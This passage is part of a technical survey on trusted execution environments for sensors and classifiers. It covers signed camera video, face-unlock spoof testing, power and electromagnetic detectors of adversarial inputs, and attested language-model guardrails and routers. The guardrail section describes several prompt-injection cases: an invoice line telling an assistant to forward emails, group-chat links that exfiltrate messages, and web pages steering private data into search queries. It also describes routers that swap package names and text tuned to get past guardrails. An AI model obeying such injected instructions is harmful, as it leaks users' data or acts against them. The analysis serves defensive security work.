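The test board, a Raspberry Pi 3, also lacked the memory controller that enforces TrustZone's isolation. Yuhala, Ménétrey and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fortress* that this board can't protect memory with TrustZone. Guo and Lin's experiment shows that the small driver works, but a real product would need a board that can enforce the isolation.

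Fortress moves the driver code that handles a device's data into the secure world and leaves the code that only manages clocks and power in Linux. At start-up, trusted firmware reserves the device's memory for the secure world. Malware can still cut the device's power, but it can't read or change the data.

Yuhala and colleagues tested this on an audio interface, where 66.82% of the driver's code had to go into the secure world. Reading the device's registers took as long there as in Linux. However, passing the data from OP-TEE's core to an application in the secure world took about 113 times as long as the equivalent copy in Linux, because OP-TEE makes extra copies and checks access rights. At that ratio, a video frame that Linux copies in 1 millisecond would take about 113 milliseconds. The ratio may be lower for large frames, since part of the time is the same for every call, but a designer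 would have to measure it.

If a sensor encrypts its own data, its driver doesn't need to be trusted and can stay in the normal world. Apple's *Biometric security* describes how the Touch ID fingerprint reader does this. At the factory, each built-in reader and its Secure Enclave receive a shared key, which they use to agree on a key for each session. The phone's main processor passes the fingerprint data to the enclave but can't read it, and the enclave can detect any change. The sensor needs its own key and encryption hardware, which a cheap camera module may not have.

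### Video signed by the camera

A signature can also protect the frame over a longer route, for example from a phone to a data centre and then to a viewer. *Vronicle* (Liu, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that lets viewers check which camera recorded a video and how software edited it. The camera signs the video together with details such as its time, frame rate and number of frames. A series of SGX enclaves on a server then decodes the video, applies filters such as sharpening, and encodes the result.

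Each enclave verifies the previous enclave's signature, performs its one task on the frame, adds its own measurement to the record and signs the output. The viewer only has to check the last signature and compare the measurements with a list of approved programs. The last enclave also counts the frames, so an attacker who drops or reorders some of them can't obtain a signed video. To stop an attacker from swapping the video after it is checked but before it is used, the first enclave makes a private copy and decodes only that copy.

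A similar gap can occur on the phone that records the video. The prototype used SafetyNet, a Google service that checked whether anyone had tampered with a phone's software, but an attacker could take over the phone just after the check. The app therefore creates a new signing key, requests a check, records the video, and requests a second check tied to the same key. It signs the video only after the second check, then erases the key. SafetyNet couldn't detect every attack on the operating system's core, so Liu and colleagues also describe a safer design in which the camera app runs in TrustZone.

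Vronicle took about 44 seconds to upload and process a 10-second video, so it is too slow for live use. Running each task in its own enclave, instead of all of them in one, added 14.3% to the total time with two filters and 118.9% with six. The roadside camera would need only a few steps, such as decoding and scaling, but they would have to run many times faster than in the prototype.

A signature proves where the picture came from, but not that the scene was real. Even a perfectly protected camera would sign a picture of a cardboard stop sign or an adversarial patch, so a trusted sensor path can't replace a detector.

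### Face unlock on phones

Phones that unlock by face recognition have to withstand both injection attacks behind the camera and presentation attacks in front of it. Apple's Face ID has defences against both.

The phone projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face to measure its shape. This produces a series of flat infrared images and depth maps, which the phone signs and sends to the Secure Enclave, a separate processor with its own protected memory. According to Apple, the camera takes the images and depth maps in a random order and projects a random pattern specific to the device, to counter digital and physical fakes.

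The random order should make old recordings useless. For example, if a series had eight captures, each equally likely to be an image or a depth map, a recording of an earlier series would have a 1 in 256 chance of matching the new order. The device-specific pattern should prevent an attacker from using data captured on another phone.

Face recognition needs a neural network, and running it on an unprotected accelerator would expose the images again. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* explains that chips from the A11 to the A13 had a neural engine inside the enclave. Since the A14, the enclave has shared the phone's main neural engine, which switches into a secure mode for this work. A hardware controller resets the engine at each switch, and the enclave's tasks use separate, encrypted memory. Enclaves since the A11 can also detect when someone replaces their memory contents with an older version.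 The servers affected by DDRop lacked this protection.

Inside the enclave, one set of networks compares the face with the owner's stored data, and Apple's *Facial matching security* describes an additional network trained to recognise photos and masks. Face ID is therefore a widely used example of a manipulated-input detector that runs in protected hardware and receives authenticated sensor data. It depends on a depth camera and on one company's control of the sensor, chip and software. A company building a roadside camera from standard parts has neither. Apple's description gives no figures for how often photos or masks get past the network.

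Google sets security limits that every Android phone manufacturer has to meet. The Android Open Source Project's *Measure biometric unlock security* requires two separate assessments. The first tests whether an attacker who has taken over the operating system can read the biometric data or inject false data. The pipeline counts as secure if the attacker can do neither. The second measures the spoof acceptance rate, the share of attempts in which a fake unlocks the phone. A phone could reject every mask and still accept an injected recording, or the reverse.

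The results determine the phone's biometric class. Level A fakes are generally easy to make, and Level B fakes take more skill or equipment:

| Class | Secure pipeline required? | Spoof acceptance, all fakes | Level A fakes | Level B fakes | Longest time before the phone asks for a PIN or password |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (strong) | Yes | 0–7% | At most 7% | At most 20% | 72 hours |
| 2 (weak) | Yes | 7–20% | At most 20% | At most 30% | 24 hours |
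| 1 (convenience) | No | 20–30% | At most 30% | At most 40% | 24 hours |

No single type of fake may succeed more than 40% of the time in any class. Apps can use Class 2 and Class 3 biometrics to confirm a user's identity, but only Class 3 can unlock an app's encryption keys.

Phones in all three classes must also accept a random stranger at most once in 50,000 attempts. A Class 3 phone exactly at that limit, with a spoof acceptance rate of 7%, would be 3,500 times as likely to accept a fake as a stranger, so accuracy on ordinary faces is a poor guide to resistance to attack. Class 2 phones can ask for a PIN after three failed attempts. If a fake works 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, it has a 49% chance of unlocking the phone within three attempts.

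Testers measure spoof acceptance with printed photos, images and videos on screens, and 3D-printed masks. They first look for the phone's weakest point by changing the light and moving the fake around the camera in steps of 10 degrees. They may also bend a photo to imitate the curve of the cheeks, or cut holes in it for the tester's own eyes. A fake counts only if it would unlock the phone with the anti-spoofing check turned off, because otherwise testers couldn't tell whether that check had stopped it.

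Testers then use the best position to make at least 10 attempts for each of at least 10 people. If *E* is the number of people, *U* the number of attempts for each, and Sᵢ the number of successful attempts for person *i*, then

spoof acceptance rate = (S₁ + … + S_E) / (U·E).

Seven successes in 100 attempts give a rate of 7%, just within the limit for Class 3. The Android Open Source Project recommends a margin of error of 5 percentage points, so a phone with this result could have a true rate from 2% to 12% and might belong in Class 2.

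The face test mainly covers copies of the owner's face. It leaves out lights and printed patterns designed to confuse the recognition network, which are the phone equivalent of adversarial patches. The Android Open Source Project says that nobody has yet shown such attacks to work against systems with depth cameras, but it thinks this is plausible and plans to add them to the test if someone does.

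## Can power use and processor counters reveal a manipulated input?

The detectors described so far examine an image or the numbers a classifier computes from it. A detector can also monitor the hardware while the classifier runs. A perturbed stop sign that the camera labels "speed limit" tends to produce unusual activations, which is the premise of activation-based detectors. Different activations mean that different numbers move through the chip, which slightly changes how much current it draws, what signals it emits and how often it fetches data from main memory.

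Such a detector doesn't need the image or the classifier's weights, so it might fit in a small enclave. It can probably catch only attacks that cause the classifier to make a mistake, so it would likely miss a cardboard stop sign or a replayed recording.

### AdvScan

*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) measures the power use of a microcontroller while it runs a small neural network. The paper assumes the device's owner has licensed the network as a finished program and can't look inside it, but can put a 10-ohm resistor in the supply line. The voltage across the resistor rises and falls with the current, and a series of voltage readings is called a power trace.

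Before the device goes into service, the owner prepares a reference for each label:

1. The network classifies about 100 ordinary inputs with that label, and the owner records a trace of its last layer each time.
2. A filter keeps only the part of each trace within 10 kHz of 26.25 MHz, where the chip's activity shows up consistently. This removes most of the random noise.
3. One filtered trace, picked at random, becomes the template.
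4. The owner correlates every other trace with the template. The correlation *r* is 1 if two traces rise and fall together and about 0 if they are unrelated.

When a new input arrives, AdvScan records one trace, filters it and correlates it with the template for the label that the network has just given. A t-test then compares the result with the ordinary correlations:

t = (r − r̄) / (s / √n),

where r̄ is the mean of the ordinary correlations and *s* their standard deviation. The test converts *t* into a p-value, the probability that an ordinary input would land at least this far from the mean. AdvScan flags the input if the p-value is below 0.00001.

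Suppose the ordinary correlations for "speed limit" have a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.01. A perturbed stop sign that the model labels "speed limit" has a correlation of 0.84, which is 6 standard deviations below the mean. The threshold is about 4.7 standard deviations below the mean, so AdvScan flags the frame. A frame with a correlation of 0.88 would pass.

This example sets *n* to 1, for the single new trace. The paper defines *n* only as the sample size, so an engineer could easily set it to 100, the number of ordinary traces. The threshold would then shrink to 0.47 standard deviations, and about 64% of ordinary inputs would trigger an alarm. Of the two values, only *n* = 1 fits AdvScan's results.

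Paul and Zuzak tested AdvScan on two microcontrollers, the STM32F303RC and the STM32L562RE. Each ran a small network for MNIST digits, a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and a network that recognises spoken commands. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and CW. Across 318,400 ordinary and adversarial inputs, AdvScan missed 40 attacks, 24 of them on the speech network, and raised no false alarms.

The roadside camera would probably raise some false alarms. If the correlations follow a normal distribution, as the t-test assumes, the threshold produces one false alarm per 100,000 ordinary inputs, or about 26 a day at 30 frames a second. Paul and Zuzak checked this assumption with 100 values per label, too few to show whether it holds for events as rare as one in 100,000. They also don't give separate results for ordinary images that the network mislabels. AdvScan may flag these images too, because it compares them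 with the template for the wrong label.

### The delay in gated and passive modes

In gated mode, AdvScan delays each answer by about 1.6 milliseconds if the same chip does the analysis. In passive mode, the device sends the trace to a second microcontroller and doesn't wait for the verdict. Each trace takes up 10 KB, so the delay depends mainly on the connection between the chips:

| Where the analysis runs | Time until the verdict | Share of the camera's frames it could check |
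|---|---|---|
| Same chip | 2.6 ms | All |
| Second chip, SPI connection | 12.6 ms | All |
| Second chip, I²C connection | 228 ms | About one in 7 |
| Second chip, UART connection | 871 ms | About one in 26 |

Paul and Zuzak calculated the transfer times from nominal connection speeds rather than measuring them. The totals also include only 0.96 milliseconds for running the network, which is implausible for ResNet-20. Even at 100 MHz, a chip completes fewer than 100,000 cycles in that time, while ResNet-20 needs about 40 million multiplications. The figure for the time AdvScan adds may still be right, since that time doesn't depend on the size of the network.

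The same-chip version raises a more serious doubt. The microcontrollers' built-in converters take about 5 million readings a second, compared with 105 million for the external converter, which is too few to record a 26.25 MHz signal directly. The paper doesn't report detection rates separately for the two, so the high accuracy and the short delay may come from different set-ups.

### Attackers who know about AdvScan

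Paul and Zuzak also tested an attacker who knows the threshold and can see AdvScan's p-values. This attacker starts with a strong perturbation and weakens it until AdvScan no longer flags the image. In all 500 trials for each attack, the network was labeling the image correctly again by that point.

However, this attacker changes only the strength of the perturbation and does not try to shape the power trace. A stronger attack might not need a model of the chip's power use. AdvScan examines the last layer, whose weights are fixed, so the trace depends mainly on the activations that enter it. An attacker who knows the weights could perturb the stop sign until these activations match those of an ordinary speed-limit sign. The two traces should then look alike. Tramèr and colleagues defeated The Odds are Odd in a similar way, by matching an ordinary image's raw scores. Until somebody tries this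 on AdvScan, its detection rate applies only to attackers who ignore the power trace.

### Drift and recalibration

Power use also changes with temperature and as the chip ages. AdvScan can't distinguish this drift from an attack, a hardware fault or a change to the network. Paul and Zuzak recommend repeating the preparation periodically but didn't measure how quickly accuracy declines or how often the preparation needs repeating.

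Recalibration could be a burden for a camera that works through frost and summer heat. Each device needs its own templates, and each recalibration needs about 100 images per label that the owner knows to be ordinary. Storing these images would take about 46 MB for three labels, assuming colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Using live frames instead would save the space, but if someone had already put stickers on a sign, the altered sign would become part of the reference.

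### Electromagnetic emissions

*EMShepherd* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2023) uses a probe near the chip to record its electromagnetic emissions instead of measuring its supply line. The recorded signal is divided into segments that roughly follow the network's layers. For each segment, a separate neural network predicts the label from the emissions alone. An autoencoder trained on ordinary inputs then checks whether the combination of predictions is normal for the label the classifier gave.

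The classifier ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure, and sorted small pictures of clothing. At a false positive rate of 10%, EMShepherd caught an average of 91% of PGD attacks and 94% of CW attacks. It did worst when the false label was "T-shirt" or "shirt", catching only 66% to 75%, because the classifier often confuses similar clothes. EMShepherd took 169 milliseconds to reach a verdict. At a 10% false positive rate, it would raise three false alarms a second on the roadside camera.

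The method also needs fast measuring equipment. The guesses from the first segment were about 65% to 68% accurate with at least 2 billion readings a second, but only 32% accurate with 1 billion or fewer. Ding and colleagues consider it extremely hard to design an image that also controls the emissions, but they didn't test such an attack.

### Conflicting results from processor counters

Most processors already contain performance counters, which record events such as cache misses (requests for data that is not in the processor's fast local memory). Das, Werner and colleagues note in *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* that modern processors can count hundreds of kinds of event, but that researchers have done little systematic study of how best to use them.

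*AdvHunter* (Alam and Maniatakos, 2024) uses these counters to look for adversarial examples with access only to the classifier's label. It describes ordinary readings with Gaussian mixture models, which combine several bell curves. A reading that is improbable under all the curves suggests an attack. Later papers cite slightly different accuracies for AdvHunter. Paul and Zuzak list 98.74%, and Bouhlal and Brust, in *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, give up to 99.25% for cache misses.

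*Can Hardware Performance Counters Detect Adversarial Inputs?* (Derasari, Koppineedi and Venkataramani, 2020), an earlier study, reached the opposite conclusion. It tested FGSM with an ε of 0.01. According to Bouhlal and Brust's summary, some counters changed by 1%, but not consistently enough to separate adversarial from ordinary inputs.

Results from graphics processors vary as well. Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2021), in *Detect Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks With GPU Monitoring*, tested 14 attacks on 12 networks and three image datasets. Their detector used 12 indicators that NVIDIA's monitoring software reports, and its accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 90%. Bouhlal and Brust found no useful signal in the power, temperature and processor load of a Jetson AGX Orin. For FGSM, their detector had an AUC of 49.3% when it used these measurements and almost 100% when it used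 features of the image itself, though they trained each detector on the same attack they tested it on.

Part of the explanation is how closely each detector can watch the network:

| Hardware | Measurement | Readings per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller (AdvScan) | Current during one layer | 105 million with the external converter | 99.99% accuracy |
| FPGA (EMShepherd) | Emissions during each segment | At least 2 billion for best results | 91–94% of attacks caught, 10% false positives |
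| Graphics card | Load, power and similar indicators | About 33 | Accuracy from below 60% to above 90% |
| Jetson AGX Orin | Load, power and temperature of the whole system | 100 | AUC of 48–51% |

A network that takes 5 milliseconds can start and finish between two readings on the Jetson. The readings also include everything else running under Linux, which can easily hide a small change. Counters inside an AI accelerator avoid some of this noise, and Bouhlal and Brust cite one such design that reached up to 98% accuracy against DeepFool.

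AdvHunter succeeded where Derasari and colleagues failed, but both used processor counters, so the speed of the readings doesn't explain the difference. The strength of the attack may matter, but AdvScan also detected perturbations with an ε of 0.01. Another possible reason is that ordinary images with different labels already produce different readings, so a detector that doesn't compare images with the same label could miss a 1% change. Testing both approaches on the same processor, network and attacks would settle the question, but nobody appears to have done so.

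The order of the images can also distort such tests. Bouhlal and Brust first ran the images one group at a time, but noticed that the graphics processor's warm-up affected the measurements, so they switched to alternating between ordinary and altered images. Otherwise, a detector could appear to recognise attacks when it is only picking up a change in the chip's temperature. Paul and Zuzak don't describe a similar step.

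### Measuring an enclave from inside and outside

None of these experiments ran the classifier in a TEE. One of AdvScan's chips, the STM32L562RE, has TrustZone, but Paul and Zuzak didn't use it.

Counters may be unavailable for protected code. When a processor enters a production SGX enclave, it normally stops counting that thread's events so that they don't leak information to the operating system. On Arm chips, trusted firmware can control whether the counters record activity in the secure world, and it usually turns this off. An engineer could turn it on for a detector in the secure world, but the firmware would then have to clear the counters before normal-world code could read them. TDX can give a virtual machine its own counters, which the host can't read.

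If the classifier runs in the normal world, the counters work, but malware that controls the operating system can falsify their readings. Power readings are harder to forge, because the secure world can reserve the converter for itself. But the malware could run the classifier on a stored picture of a speed-limit sign while the camera films a stop sign. The power trace would then be genuine and match the false label.

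The larger problem is that a signal must depend on the input to reveal an attack, so anyone else who measures the signal also learns something about the input. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, a neural network identified the type of clothing from one segment of the emissions with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing. This kind of leak matters little if the input is a public road sign, but it could expose a patient's diagnosis. AdvScan's resistor would also give anyone who opens the case a convenient place to measure the signal.

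Enclave designers therefore try to remove the signals that these detectors need. PRIVADO, for example, ensures that a network accesses memory in the same order for every input. Cache misses should then hardly depend on the image, which would leave AdvHunter with little to measure. Power use might still vary, because the values being processed would differ. *Guard Cache* (Mosquera, Kavi and colleagues, 2023) creates false cache hits and misses to mislead an eavesdropper, which would probably confuse a detector too. *DeepCloak* (2018) proposes hiding a program's activity with carefully designed noise, which requires smaller changes than random noise.

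If an enclave contains both the classifier and the detector, there is little reason to measure power, because the detector can read the activations directly. This can also take less memory. The last layer of ResNet-20 receives 64 activations, so their average for one label takes 256 bytes, while an AdvScan template takes 10 KB. Power measurements make more sense in the situation Paul and Zuzak describe, where the owner of the device can't inspect the network's internals.

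## What does a language-model guardrail gain from running in an enclave?

A guardrail is a classifier or set of rules that screens the text going into and out of a language model. It can check a user's prompt, a document the model retrieves, the model's answer, or a tool call, which is a request for other software to do something, such as send an email. As with an image detector, people can craft inputs that get past a guardrail, and whoever runs the machine can switch it off.

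An enclave helps with only one weakness of a language-model guardrail, which is that users can't otherwise check whether a company really runs the guardrail it advertises. It also lets the guardrail screen private messages that the company itself can't read.

### Manipulated text

An attacker who perturbs an image changes each pixel value by at most ε, and researchers can test a detector at that limit. Text has no comparable limit. Adding "not" to "approve the payment" reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. Often the attacker wrote the whole text, so there is no original to compare it with. Tramèr's plausibility check, which compares a detector at one distance with a classifier at half that distance, therefore has no obvious equivalent for guardrails.

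Manipulated text can look ordinary. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for some other reason. Suppose an assistant summarises a supplier's invoice, and one line of the invoice is an instruction to forward the last ten emails to a certain address. An employee would ignore that line, but the model might follow it. In *Security and Privacy Assessment* (2025), Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues reviewed WhatsApp's message summaries for the security firm NCC Group, at Meta's request. They explain that a model receives its instructions and the user's material as a single block of text, and that untrusted input can manipulate every current language model.

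The same sentence would be harmless if the user had typed it, since people ask assistants to forward emails. A guardrail therefore has to check where text came from as well as what it means.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

People who use an AI agent online normally can't tell whether its developer runs a guardrail. Sahara AI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a fictional investment assistant that advertises fact-checked answers. Its developer has secretly turned off the fact-checker and told the agent to promote the company's own stock.

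Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use remote attestation to expose this kind of deception while keeping the developer's agent private:

1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail and its settings into a wrapper program and loads the program into an enclave. The hardware computes its measurement *m*.
2. The developer then loads the private agent, including its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The measurement doesn't cover the agent, so the developer never has to publish it.
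3. When a user sends a message *x*, the wrapper runs the agent and applies the guardrail to its inputs, tool calls and outputs. The result is an answer *r*.
4. The wrapper computes the hash *d* = H(*x*, *r*) and requests an attestation document that contains *m* and *d*. The TEE platform signs the document.
5. The user checks the signature, compares *m* with the value for the published code, and recomputes *d* from the message and the answer.

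Jin and colleagues built this in an AWS Nitro enclave with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and replies to people on chat platforms. Inside the enclave, a local proxy is the only route from the agent to its language model, GPT-5.1, so the agent can't avoid the guardrail by calling the model directly. Because they also turned off streaming, which would show the user an answer while the model is still writing it, the guardrail works as gated detection.

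They tried two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, and Loki checks factual claims by searching the web. The enclave made everything slower, mainly because of encryption and network proxies:

| Task | Without an enclave | With an enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Writing an answer in the safety test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
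| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Writing an answer in the fact-checking test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

Each attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and the user's check took 5 milliseconds. With one Llama Guard check, a reply would take about 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5. The percentages are rough because the time to write an answer varied a lot between messages.

The enclave needed a server that costs $0.192 an hour (about $140 a month), 18.5 times the price of a small server that can run the agent without an enclave (about $8 a month). Jin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to memory, since a Nitro enclave has to hold its entire system in memory.

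In tests of the verification, 10 trials changed a line of the guardrail's code, 100 changed a random byte of the attestation document, and 100 changed the answer. The user's check caught every change. This shows that the cryptography works as intended, but none of the trials tested whether the guardrail itself could be fooled.

The guardrail, Llama Guard, was much less reliable. It caught 54% of unsafe texts (recall), and 59% of its alarms were correct (precision), which gives an F1 score of 0.56. It also flagged 11% of safe texts. These figures imply that about 23% of the test texts were unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe, as might be the case in an ordinary chat service, about one alarm in 21 would be correct.

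### What the attestation covers

Llama Guard ran outside the enclave. The wrapper sent it the text through OpenRouter, a commercial service that forwards requests to model providers. The attestation therefore covers the code that sends the text and acts on the reply, but not the classifier itself. A provider could answer "safe" every time, and the user's attestation check would still succeed. Jin and colleagues note that the wrapper can verify that it has reached the genuine service, but leave users to decide whether to trust that service.

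Running the classifier in the enclave would close this gap but take far more memory. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters, which take 16 GB at two bytes each, about as much as the test server's entire memory. A GPU TEE would be more practical.

A user who sees "guardrail attested" next to an answer could take it to mean any of three things:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| This code ran | The measurement and the signature | The TEE is sound, somebody has audited the code, and the measurement covers everything that affects the verdict |
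| It saw this text | The hash of the message and the answer | The code hashes the same text that it checks, and the user recomputes the hash |
| Its verdict was right | None in the attestation | Only tests of the guardrail can show how often this is true |

The first claim can fail because of a single unmeasured setting. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), developers need to measure critical data and never trust unmeasured data. The code also has to be current. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that WhatsApp's system didn't check the age of the proof for an enclave's software, so an attacker could have kept running an old version with known flaws. Meta fixed this. An outdated guardrail with a well-known weakness would likewise produce a valid attestation, and users could detect the problem only if they knew which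 version to expect.

Another risk in Proof-of-Guardrail is that the developer's private agent runs in the same enclave as the guardrail. If the agent can execute commands there, it might bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts and other non-executable material from the developer.

The public demonstration doesn't fully support the second claim, because it hashes the answer but not the user's message. Suppose a user asks whether to put all their savings into a new cryptocurrency. A dishonest developer could ask the agent a harmless question, obtain an attested "Yes, that is a good idea", and show it to the user as the reply. The full design prevents this by including the message in the hash. But the hash still doesn't cover web pages or documents that the agent reads, so the user has to rely on the audited code to screen them.

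Attackers who can keep adjusting their text against a guardrail usually get past current ones. Bakos Lang and colleagues regard guardrails as at best an extra layer of defence, not a hard security boundary. Proof-of-Guardrail makes such attacks easier in one respect, because users can verify the guardrail only if its code is public. A dishonest developer can run a private copy and rewrite the agent's instructions until its misleading advice passes. Every answer then comes with a valid attestation. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

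### Attested routers

Services like OpenRouter add a security risk. A router decrypts each request, chooses a provider and encrypts the request again, so its operator can read and change everything that passes through. If a coding agent's model issues a command to install a software package, a malicious router can change the command to install a similarly named package containing malware. A guardrail on the user's computer would probably miss this, because it receives only the altered command, which looks like any other installation.

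Xie and colleagues built a router called AEGIS to prevent changes to requests and answers. A small program on the user's computer checks the router's enclave before sending it any text. The enclave then forwards the request unchanged to a provider whose address is part of the measured code, and returns the answer unchanged. The router's operator still handles accounts and billing but sees only encrypted text.

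Four attacks were tested, and all of them worked on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS: rewriting tool calls, swapping package names, making changes only when a certain trigger appears, and searching the traffic for passwords and keys. AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to short requests, 2.0 from the enclave and the rest from ordinary forwarding. A 4 MB request, such as one with large images, took 183 milliseconds longer.

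AEGIS has only 851 lines of trusted code because it doesn't interpret the text. Other attested gateways do more inside the enclave, such as choosing the provider. Using a counting method that gives 1,236 lines for AEGIS, Xie and colleagues counted 10,434 in the closest open-source gateway. To test whether users could realistically audit so little code, they planted ten security flaws and asked two AI coding agents to find them. One found eight and the other found all ten.

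However, AEGIS delivers poisoned documents unaltered, just as it does harmless ones. It also depends on the provider being honest. If Jin and colleagues had accessed Llama Guard through AEGIS, users would know that no router had altered the verdict, but not that the provider had run the right model. A guardrail inside the router could block harmful text and leave the rest unchanged, but users would then have to audit a much larger program.

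### Screening prompts that the operator can't read

Most AI companies can look through prompts for signs of abuse and suspend the accounts responsible. Some newer services process prompts in TEEs so that the company can't read them, which means any screening by the service also has to happen inside the TEE.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes one such system. A program called the orchestrator runs in a confidential virtual machine, where it receives each request and passes it to models in other confidential virtual machines, which can use NVIDIA H100 graphics processors. Some of these models may classify their inputs. Meta designed the system so that the company can't observe the results or infer them from the amount of data that passes between the orchestrator and a classifier.

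Bakos Lang and colleagues describe one of these guardrails. After one model summarises a user's messages, a second model in a separate TEE checks whether the summary complies with Meta's standards. The summarising model is openly available, but the guardrail is private to Meta.

Cloudflare, an outside company, logs the hashes of the system's components, and WhatsApp connects only to enclaves whose components are in the log. The log includes an "integrity database" and thresholds for "integrity checks", which are probably part of the screening. Researchers can inspect the programs, but Meta keeps the models and their system prompts private. Outsiders can therefore tell when Meta changes the guardrail model, but not what the model blocks.

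This privacy also limits how Meta can respond to abuse. WhatsApp uses anonymous credentials, which show that a request comes from a genuine user without revealing which one. The guardrail can refuse a request, but Meta can't suspend someone for repeated attempts if it knows neither the person nor the verdict. The orchestrator keeps no data between requests, so it can't build the record of earlier attempts that a stateful detector needs. If a guardrail stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker needs 20 on average to get through. Meta limits how often each user can make requests, which slows such an attack. Keeping a record inside the enclave could help further, but it would conflict with Meta's promise not to retain messages.

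Mistakes are hard to find for the same reason. A company that can read prompts can examine the ones its guardrail handled wrongly, while Meta has to rely on test data and on what users choose to report. WhatsApp lets users export a record of their own requests, the responses and the attestations.

In May 2026, Meta extended the system to open-ended conversations with Incognito Chat. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* says nobody, including Meta, can read these chats, but doesn't mention screening for abuse. Quartz (2026) reports that WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, said the assistant would decline or redirect some lines of questioning. According to eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*, Meta said its guardrails would refuse harmful or illegal requests. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, supported keeping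 such questions private but worried that nobody would be accountable for the AI's answers.

Google has published even less about screening. Its *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs Gemini models on protected hardware and allows no human access to user data, even in emergencies. A separate server checks the user's device, limits the number of requests and issues an anonymous token. The document doesn't describe screening prompts for abuse, though the models may refuse some requests themselves.

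Prompt injection can also threaten the privacy these systems are meant to provide. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered it a minor risk for message summaries, because the model had no access to sensitive functions and the worst outcome was an incorrect summary. However, they identified a way for someone who joins a group late to steal earlier messages, by posting instructions that make the model add a link to another member's summary. Clicking the link would send the messages to the attacker, though other members would probably notice the post.

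Web search has since created a more direct route for private data to leak. When a question needs current information, the model writes a search query, which leaves the TEE unencrypted and goes through Meta to a search company. A malicious web page could include instructions for the model to put private details into its next query. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, so up to 500 characters could leak per prompt. Meta also removes the user's identity and shows the user every query. But Meta still claims in its threat analysis that prompt injection can't expose data to outsiders because features never share data with anyone else, which isn't true of web search.

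For scam detection in WhatsApp, Meta chose a more open design. The model runs on the user's phone, so the messages it checks don't have to leave the device. Meta publishes the model's weights so that researchers can verify that it looks only for scams, and lists every version in a public ledger before releasing it. But scammers can use the published weights to test their messages in advance. Keeping a guardrail's weights private in an enclave makes such testing harder, but users then have to trust Meta's account of what the guardrail blocks.
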